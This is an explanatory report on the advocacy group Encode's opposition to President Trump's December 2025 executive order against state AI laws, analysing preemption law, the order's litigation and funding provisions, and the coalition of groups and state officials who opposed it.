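# Encode's opposition to Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

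## What did the December 2025 order do, and what is Encode?

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and other parts of the government to look for federal money they could withhold from states with such laws. Encode, a small advocacy group founded by a high school student in 2020, criticised the order the same day. The group had advocated for two of the measures at risk, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which concern the safety of the most capable AI models.

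### Preemption, and what a president can do alone

The dispute is about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can pass laws that override conflicting state laws, as the law professor Elizabeth Joh explains in *Constitution Breakdown #9*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible. A federal agency can sometimes do the same by making a rule, but generally only if Congress has given it the power.

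An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it cannot repeal a state law. Charlie Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research group LawAI, that the December order did not purport to preempt any state law. State AI laws remained in force after the signing, and companies still had to obey them. Trump could tell officials to use powers they already had to sue, attach conditions to grants, begin making rules, and draft a bill for Congress.

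### From the moratorium to the order

Trump's allies first tried to limit state AI laws through Congress. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of AI laws. Senators led by Ted Cruz of Texas then spent several weeks rewriting the measure to fit the Senate's rules, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Under their milder version, a state that regulated AI would have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

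Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had reportedly reached a compromise with Cruz on 30 June, but by the end of that day she was leading the effort to strike the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Early on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Cruz, the moratorium's sponsor in the Senate, was among the 99, so the count overstates how many senators opposed preemption itself.

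The next attempt came in November, through the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). The White House was preparing an order at the same time. Hendrix (2025) reported in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* that a six-page draft began to circulate on 19 November under a blunter title, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The draft attacked California's new law, SB 53, as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk.

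The White House reportedly held the draft back while Congress debated the defense bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation*. On 2 December, Scalise told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) treated his remark as a sign of defeat. On 8 December, Trump announced on social media that there "must be only One Rulebook" for AI and that an order was coming. He signed it in the Oval Office on the evening of 11 December, with Cruz, Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick present.

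### The provisions

The administration mainly complained that fifty sets of state rules make compliance expensive, especially for start-ups, and weaken the United States in its race with China. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the order, put the number of AI bills in state legislatures at over 1,000. Because that figure counts bills introduced, it is a poor measure of the rules a company actually faces. The order's opening section also charges that some states force "ideological bias" into AI models and that some regulate conduct beyond their own borders. The only state law it singles out is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination.

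Sections 3 to 8 of *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as printed in the Federal Register, contain the order's working provisions. BEAD in the table is the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which gives states federal money for high-speed internet.

| Section | Who acts | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create the AI Litigation Task Force | 30 days (10 January 2026) |
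| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Set new conditions for BEAD money | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(b) | All federal agencies | Review their discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws |
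| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on deception and AI | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 8 | Two presidential advisers | Recommend a federal law to Congress | None |

The AI Litigation Task Force's only job is to challenge in court state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. A judge can't strike down a law just because it conflicts with a president's policy, so the Task Force also needs a legal ground. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, and it allows any other ground on which the Attorney General considers the law unlawful. The state can keep enforcing its law until a court agrees with the Task Force.

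The Commerce Department's evaluation of state AI laws has no legal effect of its own, but much of the rest of the order depends on it. Commerce can refer the laws it lists to the Task Force, a state with a listed law can lose broadband money, and the FCC's deadline starts running only when the list is published. At a minimum, the department had to identify laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The second category matters for Encode because SB 53 and the RAISE Act are largely disclosure laws.

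Congress created the BEAD broadband program in 2021 with $42.45 billion. In June 2025 the Commerce Department agency that runs it withdrew approval for spending on anything other than building networks. That left a large pool of "non-deployment" funds in doubt, which Bullock cites an estimate of at more than $21 billion. Section 5(a) of the order makes states with listed laws ineligible for those funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", but doesn't specify how much the law allows. The condition applies to any state with a listed law, whereas the last drafts of the milder moratorium the Senate had struck out would have endangered BEAD money only for states that chose to take a share of a new $500 million.

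Section 5(b) is broader and vaguer. It requires agencies to determine whether they can refuse discretionary grants to states that pass the kinds of AI laws the order targets. A state that already has such a law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. According to Bullock, more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that Washington gives state and local governments each year is discretionary, though most of those programs probably cannot include a condition about AI.

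Bullock thinks section 5 is the part of the order most able to change what states do, since a legislature may drop a bill for fear of losing money, however a court would eventually rule. Poorer states with large rural populations need the broadband funds, while California and New York can afford to go without them. The threat is therefore weakest against the two laws Encode had worked for, and stronger against states that might want to copy them.

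The FCC regulates telephone, broadcast and cable services. The order required its chairman only to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting standard for AI models, and the commission could end that proceeding without adopting one. A final rule might preempt state disclosure laws if Congress has given the FCC authority over AI, which Bullock doubts. The order also required the FTC, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain in a policy statement when federal law overrides a state law that makes companies alter truthful AI outputs. The theory is that a company obeying such a law would be deceiving its customers, which the FTC Act forbids. A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, but a company or the Justice Department could cite it in court.

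**The proposed law.** Finally, the order directed Sacks, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to draft a federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. This is the only part of the order that could lead to broad preemption without serious legal doubt, but it depends entirely on Congress, where the idea had just failed twice.

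### The exception for child safety

Section 8(b) bars Sacks and Kratsios from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on child safety. It also protects some other subjects, including a state's own purchase and use of AI and most rules on data centers. But these exceptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress, and sections 3, 4 and 5 contain no similar ones. The order's text therefore allows the Attorney General to sue over a child safety law, Commerce to list it as onerous, and a federal agency to try to withhold a grant because of it.

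Sacks promised more than the order's written exception. "Kid safety, we're going to protect," he said at the signing, adding that the administration was "not pushing back on that", according to Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025), an NPR report. Taken at face value, his promise covers lawsuits and funding as well as legislation. But the Justice Department, not Sacks, decided whether to sue and whom, and the Task Force only had to consult the Special Advisor "from time to time". States could not enforce even the written exception, because section 9 says the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

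The promise may still have been sincere, and it was politically sensible. The leaked draft had contained nothing about child safety, and Republican preemption proposals usually make some concession on it. Some conservative commentators expected agencies to leave such laws alone without being told to. Bullock replies that "child safety" has no settled boundary, so states could amend many of the laws the White House dislikes to focus on children, and officials might then find a blanket exemption less attractive. In December 2025, the exemption depended on the administration's restraint.

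### Encode

Sneha Revanur launched Encode, then called Encode Justice, in July 2020, aged 15. The group was first concerned with algorithms in areas such as criminal justice. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Revanur recalled worrying at first that people would trust systems that were not good enough. After ChatGPT came out during Revanur's first year at college, Revanur worried more that society was underestimating how capable AI would get.

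Encode began as a network of unpaid high school and college students who could, for instance, get many people to call their member of Congress. Revanur found it hard to turn that energy into political results, and Encode moved towards professional lobbying and coalition building. In 2026 its staff page listed ten people, most of them in Washington. It would be out of date to call Encode a youth movement, though it is fair to call it youth-founded.

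The two staff members who matter most here are Adam Billen and Nathan Calvin. Billen was vice president of public policy when Trump signed the order and spoke to NPR for Encode that day. Billen has since become co-executive director alongside Sunny Gandhi. Revanur credits Billen with running the monthly calls that coordinate hundreds of allies against preemption. Calvin, a lawyer, is general counsel and vice president of state affairs, and so leads the legal strategy and the work in state capitals. Calvin became better known in 2025, when OpenAI had a sheriff's deputy serve a subpoena at Calvin's home during the final negotiations over SB 53. Encode had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI called the subpoena routine litigation, while Revanur saw it as a possible attempt at intimidation.

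Encode's donation page lists seven institutional funders, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Archewell Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It gives no amounts. The group refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier AI companies, but accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees. It has also worked on legislation that Trump supported, and counts the Take It Down Act as one of its successes. Trump signed the law, which targets sexual deepfakes, in May 2025, and the White House cited it in its fact sheet for the order.

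Encode had a stake in the order because of its work on state AI laws. California allows an outside organisation to cosponsor a bill formally, which Revanur says lets it take part when legislators settle the details. Encode cosponsored SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then its narrower successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Revanur says Encode's bargaining kept the law's coverage of models that companies use only internally. Seve Christian, the legislative aide who led the work on SB 53, now directs Encode's California policy. Encode says more loosely that it "helped pass" the RAISE Act. These accounts come from an advocacy group describing its own influence, though Revanur concedes that opinion in Sacramento had already shifted by the time SB 53 came up.

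Encode also says it "built and still run[s]" the coalition against preemption in Congress. In the interview, Revanur makes the more modest claim that Encode contributed alongside allies such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group.

By 11 December, Encode had one law enacted in California and a bill in New York that the legislature had passed but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed. The final order no longer mentioned SB 53 or catastrophic risk. Bullock saw the deletion as a small gain for people worried about such risks, and now thought it "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain" that the administration would go after SB 53 and similar laws.

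## What did Encode argue against the order, and do the arguments hold?

Encode's main objection was that the order would deter states from regulating AI even if it failed in court. LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* quotes Adam Billen's December 2025 remarks to NPR. "Even if everything is overturned in the executive order," Billen said, the "chilling effect on states' willingness to protect their residents" would be huge because they would all now fear a direct attack from the Trump administration. He thought the order was meant to "create massive legal uncertainty and gray areas" and let companies do whatever they want.

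The public record of Encode's response consists mostly of those remarks. Neither the group nor Revanur nor Calvin seems to have issued a separate statement or legal analysis of the order.

Billen's accusation is weaker than his prediction. Bullock also thinks the order's main goal was to get rid of state laws, despite its title's reference to a national framework. But the administration gave a reason for that. According to a passage of the order quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025), the administration must "check the most onerous and excessive laws" until Congress sets a national standard. The administration could want to discourage such laws without wanting confusion for its own sake, and Billen offered no evidence about motive. Companies also couldn't do whatever they wanted, because the state laws stayed in force. Billen's prediction could still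 be right whatever the motive was.

### What Encode had argued before the order

Encode had worked out most of its case against preemption by June 2025, when its target was the moratorium.

On 28 June Encode (2025) announced a letter to congressional leaders that it led with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. More than 140 organisations signed it, writing that the moratorium would give AI companies "no rules, no accountability, and total control". The letter focused on harm to children, including sexualised AI companions and fake nude images of classmates. Billen added that big technology companies knew they could stall legislation in Congress and now wanted to take away the states' power to act too.

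After the House passed the moratorium in May, Encode had also backed 260 state lawmakers who opposed it, warning that people would lose state protections "with no federal safeguards to take their place". This overstated the gap for deepfake pornography, one of the examples Billen named, because Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which Encode supported, that month. The argument was stronger for AI companions and the most capable models, where Congress had passed nothing comparable.

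Encode's most technical argument in June was about broadband money. Senate negotiators had rewritten the moratorium so that it was supposed to apply only to a new $500 million in BEAD funding. Encode concluded from the text that a state taking any of the new money would put its full share of the existing $42.5 billion at risk. According to the coalition's letter, the agency that runs BEAD would keep broad authority to take back earlier allocations if a state accepted new funds and then broke the moratorium. Bullock's later description of the final drafts fits this reading, though the Senate struck the provision before anyone could test it.

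The BEAD analysis does not carry over to the order, which threatens only the non-deployment funds but gives states no new money to refuse.

Two other points from June are closer to what Billen told NPR in December. Encode said the moratorium would expose small states to "lawsuits they can't afford to fend against". The letter's signatories feared that vague definitions would have a "chilling effect", leading states to avoid technology laws in general so they wouldn't lose broadband money.

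On 19 November Encode signed another joint letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), against adding preemption to the annual defense bill. The signatories argued that regulators often can't enforce general laws against discrimination or negligence without knowing how an AI system works, and that preemption could remove the rules that would give them this information. They were responding to a common defense of preemption, that states could still rely on those general laws.

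### Lawsuits over interstate commerce

Billen's "even if" assumed that the order might fail in court. Law firms with large business practices also had doubts. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) said the order's direct preemptive effect was likely to be limited, and Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) warned of significant obstacles for the administration's legal theories.

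Two days before the signing, Sacks suggested on X that the federal government's power over interstate commerce lets it override state AI laws, according to LAist. The Constitution gives that power to Congress, and Congress had declined to use it. Without a statute, the Justice Department has to rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that limits state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate trade.

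The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court case. Pork producers challenged California's rules on pork sold in the state, which affected farmers elsewhere, and lost. Bullock takes the majority opinion to mean that a state law generally survives unless the state has purposely favoured its own businesses over outsiders. Even people who want to use the doctrine against state AI laws usually admit those laws don't do this.

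They rely instead on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which the Court did not overrule in *Ross*. Arizona had required growers to pack their cantaloupes in the state. The Court ruled against Arizona and said that a law that treats everyone alike can still be struck down if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In September 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz applied this test to proposals such as the RAISE Act, arguing that they were unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment, that New York's legislature reached the opposite judgment by a large majority, and that the Court in *Pike* was careful to distinguish safety laws.

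Bullock seems to be right about SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A challenge would be more likely to succeed against a law that imposed heavy duties for a trivial benefit or exempted the state's own developers, and Bullock accepts that the AI Litigation Task Force may find such a law somewhere.

When the Justice Department did go to court, it did not make the commerce argument. In April 2026 it joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) note in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that xAI invoked the Commerce Clause, but the department's complaint did not mention interstate effects. The department argued that Colorado had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by holding companies responsible for unintended differences in outcome between groups and by exempting systems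 designed to increase diversity. That argument is little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which are not about discrimination.

An objection to compelled disclosure would be stronger, and the order itself cites the First Amendment. But a federal district court refused xAI's early request to block California's law on disclosing training data, and xAI's appeal was pending in April 2026.

The order also suggests suing over state laws that existing federal regulations preempt, but few federal AI regulations exist for a state law to conflict with. Bullock adds that an affected company could bring such a case without the government's help, and as of December 2025 Bullock knew of none against the best-known state laws.

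### Conditions on federal money

The states' legal position is less certain on BEAD funding. Congress set a formula for dividing the money, and nothing in the statute appears to let the Commerce Department withhold a state's share over an unrelated policy. The order links the two by claiming that fragmented AI rules threaten broadband construction. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously because a law requiring AI companies to disclose information would barely affect anyone building a network.

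A recent case helps the states. The Transportation Department had tried to make recipients of its grants cooperate in enforcing federal immigration law, and a group of states sued. In early November 2025, a federal district court in Rhode Island found that the department had exceeded the authority Congress gave it, acted arbitrarily in breach of the Administrative Procedure Act, and violated the Spending Clause, from which courts derive limits on grant conditions. A higher court could still reverse the ruling.

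But the BEAD statute gives the government unusual protection. It exempts BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a state would struggle to use the second of those arguments. Judges hearing suits under the statute must also uphold the agency's decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state could argue that its suit isn't "under" the statute because it challenges the use of a power Congress never granted, but courts accept that reasoning only in narrow circumstances. Bullock thinks states would have at least a decent chance of winning, but that no one knows for sure. Courts are therefore less certain to overturn the BEAD provision than any other part of the order, though it is the part most likely to worry a legislature.

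### The two agencies

The FCC has very little legal authority to preempt state AI laws. The Communications Act lets it regulate telecommunications services, which AI models are not. The Supreme Court has also made it much harder for agencies to find new powers in old statutes. Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, studied the question and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". State officials raised the same problem with the commission, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, promised only to open a proceeding and said, "We're open-minded on where that goes," FedScoop reported.

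The FTC at least has clear authority over deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026, more than three months after the order's deadline, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The statement adopts the order's theory that obeying some state laws would mean deceiving users.

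Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) identifies a gap in this theory. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving people by prominently disclosing what its model is designed to do, so a company could arguably comply with both state and federal law by disclosing that it follows the state law. The FTC might answer that a state law can be preempted merely for obstructing a federal law's purpose. Bullock objects that Colorado's original law prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require false answers. The theory applies even less to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mainly require companies to disclose safety information.

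### How a weak legal case can still deter a state

A legislature has to decide whether to pass a bill before any court has ruled. If a rural state passes its own version of SB 53, Commerce may list the law as onerous and declare the state ineligible for its non-deployment funds. The state's attorney general must then sue, ask a judge to protect the money during the case, and find a way around the protections in the BEAD statute. Whoever loses can appeal, and the state cannot safely budget for the money until the case ends. Meanwhile, the Justice Department may sue over the AI law itself, giving the state a second case to fight.

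Good odds in court may not be enough to justify passing a bill. Suppose, hypothetically, that a state expects a $200 million grant and its lawyers put the chance of winning at 80%. Passing the bill still carries an expected loss of $40 million, before legal fees and any harm from waiting. The same reasoning applies to any large grant. The benefit of passing a law like California's SB 53 may also look small if developers already publish the same documents to comply with California's. Federal officials risk much less because at first they only have to publish a list.

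Bullock agrees with Billen that the threat could discourage some states even if they would eventually win. Encode's central argument is therefore right about how the threat could work, but "all" was an exaggeration. Politicians in California and New York, which can do without the funds, may even gain from a fight with Trump. States can also sue together and share the costs, as they did over the transportation grants, and an early victory would reassure other states.

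The threat was also vague. Commerce missed its March deadline, and Cooper and colleagues found no public list by 29 April 2026. A legislature therefore couldn't tell whether its bill would count as onerous, and its lawyers probably had no penalty to challenge yet. This is close to the gray area Billen described, although the list might equally have been late because the department was slow or unsure of its position.

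### The patchwork of state laws

Supporters of the order can accept much of this and reply that some state laws should be deterred. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, repeated the White House's figure of over 1,000 state bills and complained of "a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements". A large company can pay lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules, but a start-up often can't, so differing state laws may protect the big companies that Encode distrusts.

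AI models are also hard to confine to one state. If California regulates how a company develops a model, people in Ohio will probably use the same model, though they didn't vote for California's legislators. The Consumer Choice Center's *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework* warns that New York and California could steer the whole country's efforts in this way. Trump himself emphasized competition, saying, "China is unified because they have one vote, that's President Xi."

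Congress's failure to act also strengthens the supporters' case. Encode had complained that companies can stall federal legislation. If so, the largest states will keep setting national rules by default, and a president who objects can act only through the executive branch. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the order along similar lines in *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*. Some Democrats, including Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, and its attorney general, Phil Weiser, share the concern about state rules. Both had reservations about their state's AI law and warned that a "state-by-state patchwork" made it harder to build a strong technology sector. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on it.

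But far fewer of those bills became law. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which opposed preemption, said that 38 states adopted or enacted around 100 measures in 2025. Many state AI laws also do not conflict with one another. For example, a company can obey two states' bans on fake nude images as easily as one.

The argument about start-ups also doesn't apply to the laws Encode had worked for. Encode stressed in July 2025 that SB 53 covered only a few well-resourced companies training the most advanced models. Bullock describes SB 53 as requiring safety protocols similar to ones those companies already publish. The argument is stronger against Colorado's original law, which put duties on businesses that used AI in decisions about jobs, housing or loans.

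The order may even have hurt small companies. Bellan (2025), in *Trump’s AI executive order promises ‘one rulebook’*, reported for TechCrunch that start-ups and legal experts feared long court battles, during which young companies would have to follow shifting state rules. Arnold & Porter saw a similar problem in the FTC's proposal, because until a court tests the theory, a company may not know how to satisfy both its state and the federal government. This is good evidence for Billen's claim about legal uncertainty, and it also suggests that the uncertainty would harm many companies rather than benefit them.

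Encode answered the argument about China by saying that regulation need not slow American companies down. In October 2025, days after Newsom signed SB 53, Billen called the law proof of this on a TechCrunch podcast, according to AI News' *California’s new AI safety law* (2025). The law was too new to prove this. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, who studies competition between the two countries, pointed to a different threat to the American lead. Trump had just allowed Nvidia to sell its second-most advanced chips to China, which Sobolik said could dilute the United States' "most significant advantage in the AI race". Allowing the sales makes the administration look inconsistent, but it doesn't show that fifty sets of rules would be harmless.

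The complaint about large states is the hardest to dismiss. *Ross* allows California to set conditions on what companies sell there, even when this changes how they operate elsewhere, but that does not make it a good way to govern a national technology. The obvious remedy is a federal law, and the Consumer Choice Center concedes that executive orders "cannot create the stable, long-term framework the country needs". The think tank CSIS, in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, criticises the administration for going after state laws well before a durable federal framework exists. If the Task Force wins a case, the state loses its rule and nothing replaces it until Congress acts. The order could therefore create, one law at a time, the same gap Encode warned of when it fought the moratorium.

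## Who opposed the order alongside Encode?

Encode's closest partners in opposing the order were children's and youth groups that had been signing letters to Congress with it since May 2025. Other advocacy groups issued their own statements against the order, as did governors and legislators, including Republicans whose main concern was their states' authority.

### Partners in the letters to Congress

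In May 2025 Encode, Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led 77 organisations in opposing the moratorium, according to Common Sense Media (2025). Common Sense Media reviews films, games and apps for parents, Fairplay campaigns against marketing to children, and the Young People's Alliance is a youth advocacy group.

These groups mostly argued from the experience of social media. In another 2025 letter, Common Sense Media, Encode and other signatories wrote that the last wave of unregulated technology had harmed generations of children, and that families depended on state laws for protection. Encode's joint letters were largely about children, although SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with the most capable AI models. That focus probably attracted partners such as the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which would have had less reason to sign a letter about frontier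 AI.

Design It For Us, a youth-led campaign for safer online platforms, signed with Encode in November 2025 and again in March 2026. The second time, The Tech Oversight Project (2026), Encode and about two dozen other groups opposed a House bill, H.R. 7757, complaining that it had lost every provision they had fought for.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group led by former congressman Brad Carson, also signed that letter, and both ARI and Encode signed the 2025 letter against the moratorium. Revanur calls ARI an ally, which is fair even though ARI did not sign the largest joint letter of November 2025.

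### The campaign of November 2025

Demand Progress published that letter, which was dated 19 November and opposed adding preemption to the defense bill. More than 200 organisations signed it, including Encode, Common Sense Media, Fairplay, the Young People's Alliance, Design It For Us, Greenpeace USA, Mozilla and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The privacy group EPIC, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Tech Justice Law Project, which sues AI companies over injuries, also signed. ARI, the Center for Humane Technology and the conservative Institute for Family Studies did not sign it.

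Signatures on such a long list are weak evidence of an alliance. The signatories wrote mainly about discrimination, health care decisions, deepfakes and chatbots that harm minors. They mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, the kind of danger that motivated SB 53, only at the end of a list of possible harms.

State officials sent their own letters the following week. On 24 November, over 290 state lawmakers from 43 states asked Congress to leave preemption out of the defense bill, according to MacKenzie's press release for ARI, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. They wrote that young people faced new risks online, that scammers were using AI against the elderly, and that states had to be able to respond. The release lists 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, a total of 280, so the party figures may date from before the last signatures.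 With either total, more than a third of the signatories were Republicans.

A day later, 36 attorneys general followed with a letter. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists signers from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Democrats from New York and North Carolina led the letter with Republicans from Utah and New Hampshire. Colorado's attorney general did not sign, although the order would soon single out Colorado's law.

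JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* reported that the attorneys general wanted to be able to act quickly against scams, "delusional" chatbot outputs and inappropriate conversations with children. Jeff Jackson of North Carolina complained in a statement from the state's Department of Justice that Congress could not "fail to create real safeguards and then block the states". Encode had argued nearly the same thing in June, but Jackson was also defending his own office's power to enforce the law.

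These letters concerned Congress, but on 26 November a group of House members objected to the planned order as well. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, accused the order's drafters of trying to "coerce states, by threatening federal funding", into abandoning their laws (Matsui, 2025, *Matsui Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order*).

Opponents also cited a survey that the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, ran with YouGov that month. Of the 1,000 American voters surveyed, 57% opposed Congress adding a provision to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence" to "a military spending bill", 19% supported it and 24% were unsure.

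In the institute's own figures, 70% of Harris voters opposed preemption. Among Trump voters, 43% were opposed, 25% were in favour and 32% were unsure. These figures don't support the institute's claim, which ARI repeated, of majorities against preemption "across parties".

The question also left out the main argument for preemption, that one federal standard would replace many state ones, and some respondents may have objected only to using a military bill to do it. An earlier survey shows more about what voters wanted instead. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 73% of 1,022 voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. The sponsors of both surveys were campaigning against preemption. The civil society letter of 19 November cited a Gallup poll in which 80% wanted to keep rules for AI and data security, but the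 signatories' description of the result doesn't show who respondents thought should write those rules.

By early December the campaign had got what it asked for, because Scalise had given up on the defense bill. But its organisers had focused on members of Congress, and nine days later Trump signed an order, which didn't require their votes.

### Separate responses to the order

ARI's Carson called the order a political and legal dud and predicted that it would "hit a brick wall in the courts". In ARI's press release, *President Signs Preemption Executive Order* (MacKenzie), he blamed venture capitalists for the order's theory of interstate commerce. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the order "mostly bluster" in the group's *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies’ Christmas Wish* and said states should keep regulating.

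Billen had told NPR nearly the opposite, that the order would frighten states even if courts threw it out. Both views can be right about the law. Carson and Weissman gave legislators a reason not to be afraid, which would reduce the chilling effect Billen predicted on any who believed them. Billen's warning better explained why a legally weak order was still worth fighting. Public Citizen tried to make both points, warning in the same release that the order "threatens to nullify dozens of laws".

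Weissman attributed the order to political spending by large technology companies, which he said had put at least $1.1 billion into campaign contributions and lobbying during and since the last election cycle. He said Trump had acted at their behest. The spending is a good reason to expect that the companies had access to the White House, but it does not establish that they dictated the order. Sacks and Cruz also had their own reasons for wanting it.

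Two groups focused on people allegedly harmed by chatbots. The Tech Justice Law Project had filed a wrongful death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI for Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died, and in November 2025 it brought several cases against OpenAI. Its director, Meetali Jain, said such cases had led people to demand state laws and that the industry now wanted to escape the consequences. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for criticising social media, also cited Setzer's death and that of another teenager, Adam Raine. *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption* warned of a "vacuum for accountability" because the order contained no national framework ready to replace state law.

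These cases support chatbot rules much more directly than they support SB 53. The two groups had reason to worry, since Sacks's promise to leave child safety laws alone wasn't binding. But the administration was also most willing to compromise on child safety.

EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that the order had almost no policy of its own. It wrote in *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) that the order describes risks to security, individual rights and children but "offers no solutions". When the White House published its legislative proposals in March 2026, EPIC called them "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", Broadband Breakfast reported.

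The conservative Institute for Family Studies also opposed the order. It argued that Americans like innovation, but not enough to let it threaten their families and communities. Its opposition helped critics of preemption present themselves as bipartisan, though the institute appears to have worked separately from Encode.

### Republican defenders of state authority

Before Trump signed the order, Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, asked him to issue a different AI order, "focused on human flourishing", that would protect children and strengthen American competitiveness, according to KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*.

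Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026) quoted Cox's February 2026 remarks on where state authority should begin. He said developing a model while "fighting China" was one thing, but he would get involved once a company sold sexualised chatbots to children in Utah. He expected the Supreme Court to back him.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on the other side of Cox's line because they regulate the development of models. SB 53 covers even models that a company never sells. A federal law could therefore give Cox everything he asked for in that speech while preempting Encode's main achievements. Some Utah Republicans wanted to go further than his remarks suggest. That same month the White House told them it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill with civil penalties for AI companies and protections for whistleblowers who raise safety concerns, KUER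 (2026) reported.

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected on constitutional grounds. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he posted on 8 December, "An executive order doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action," and added that Congress theoretically could. He was preparing an "AI Bill of Rights" with parental controls, privacy rules and limits on using a person's likeness without consent.

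After Trump signed the order, DeSantis said that his plans were "very consistent" with it and that it encouraged states to do much of what Florida proposed, according to Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order*. Orlando Weekly reported that he was confident Florida would win if the Justice Department sued under the dormant Commerce Clause. His reading of the order was generous, since its child safety exception would not stop a lawsuit. DeSantis opposed preemption, but he hardly opposed the order the way Encode did.

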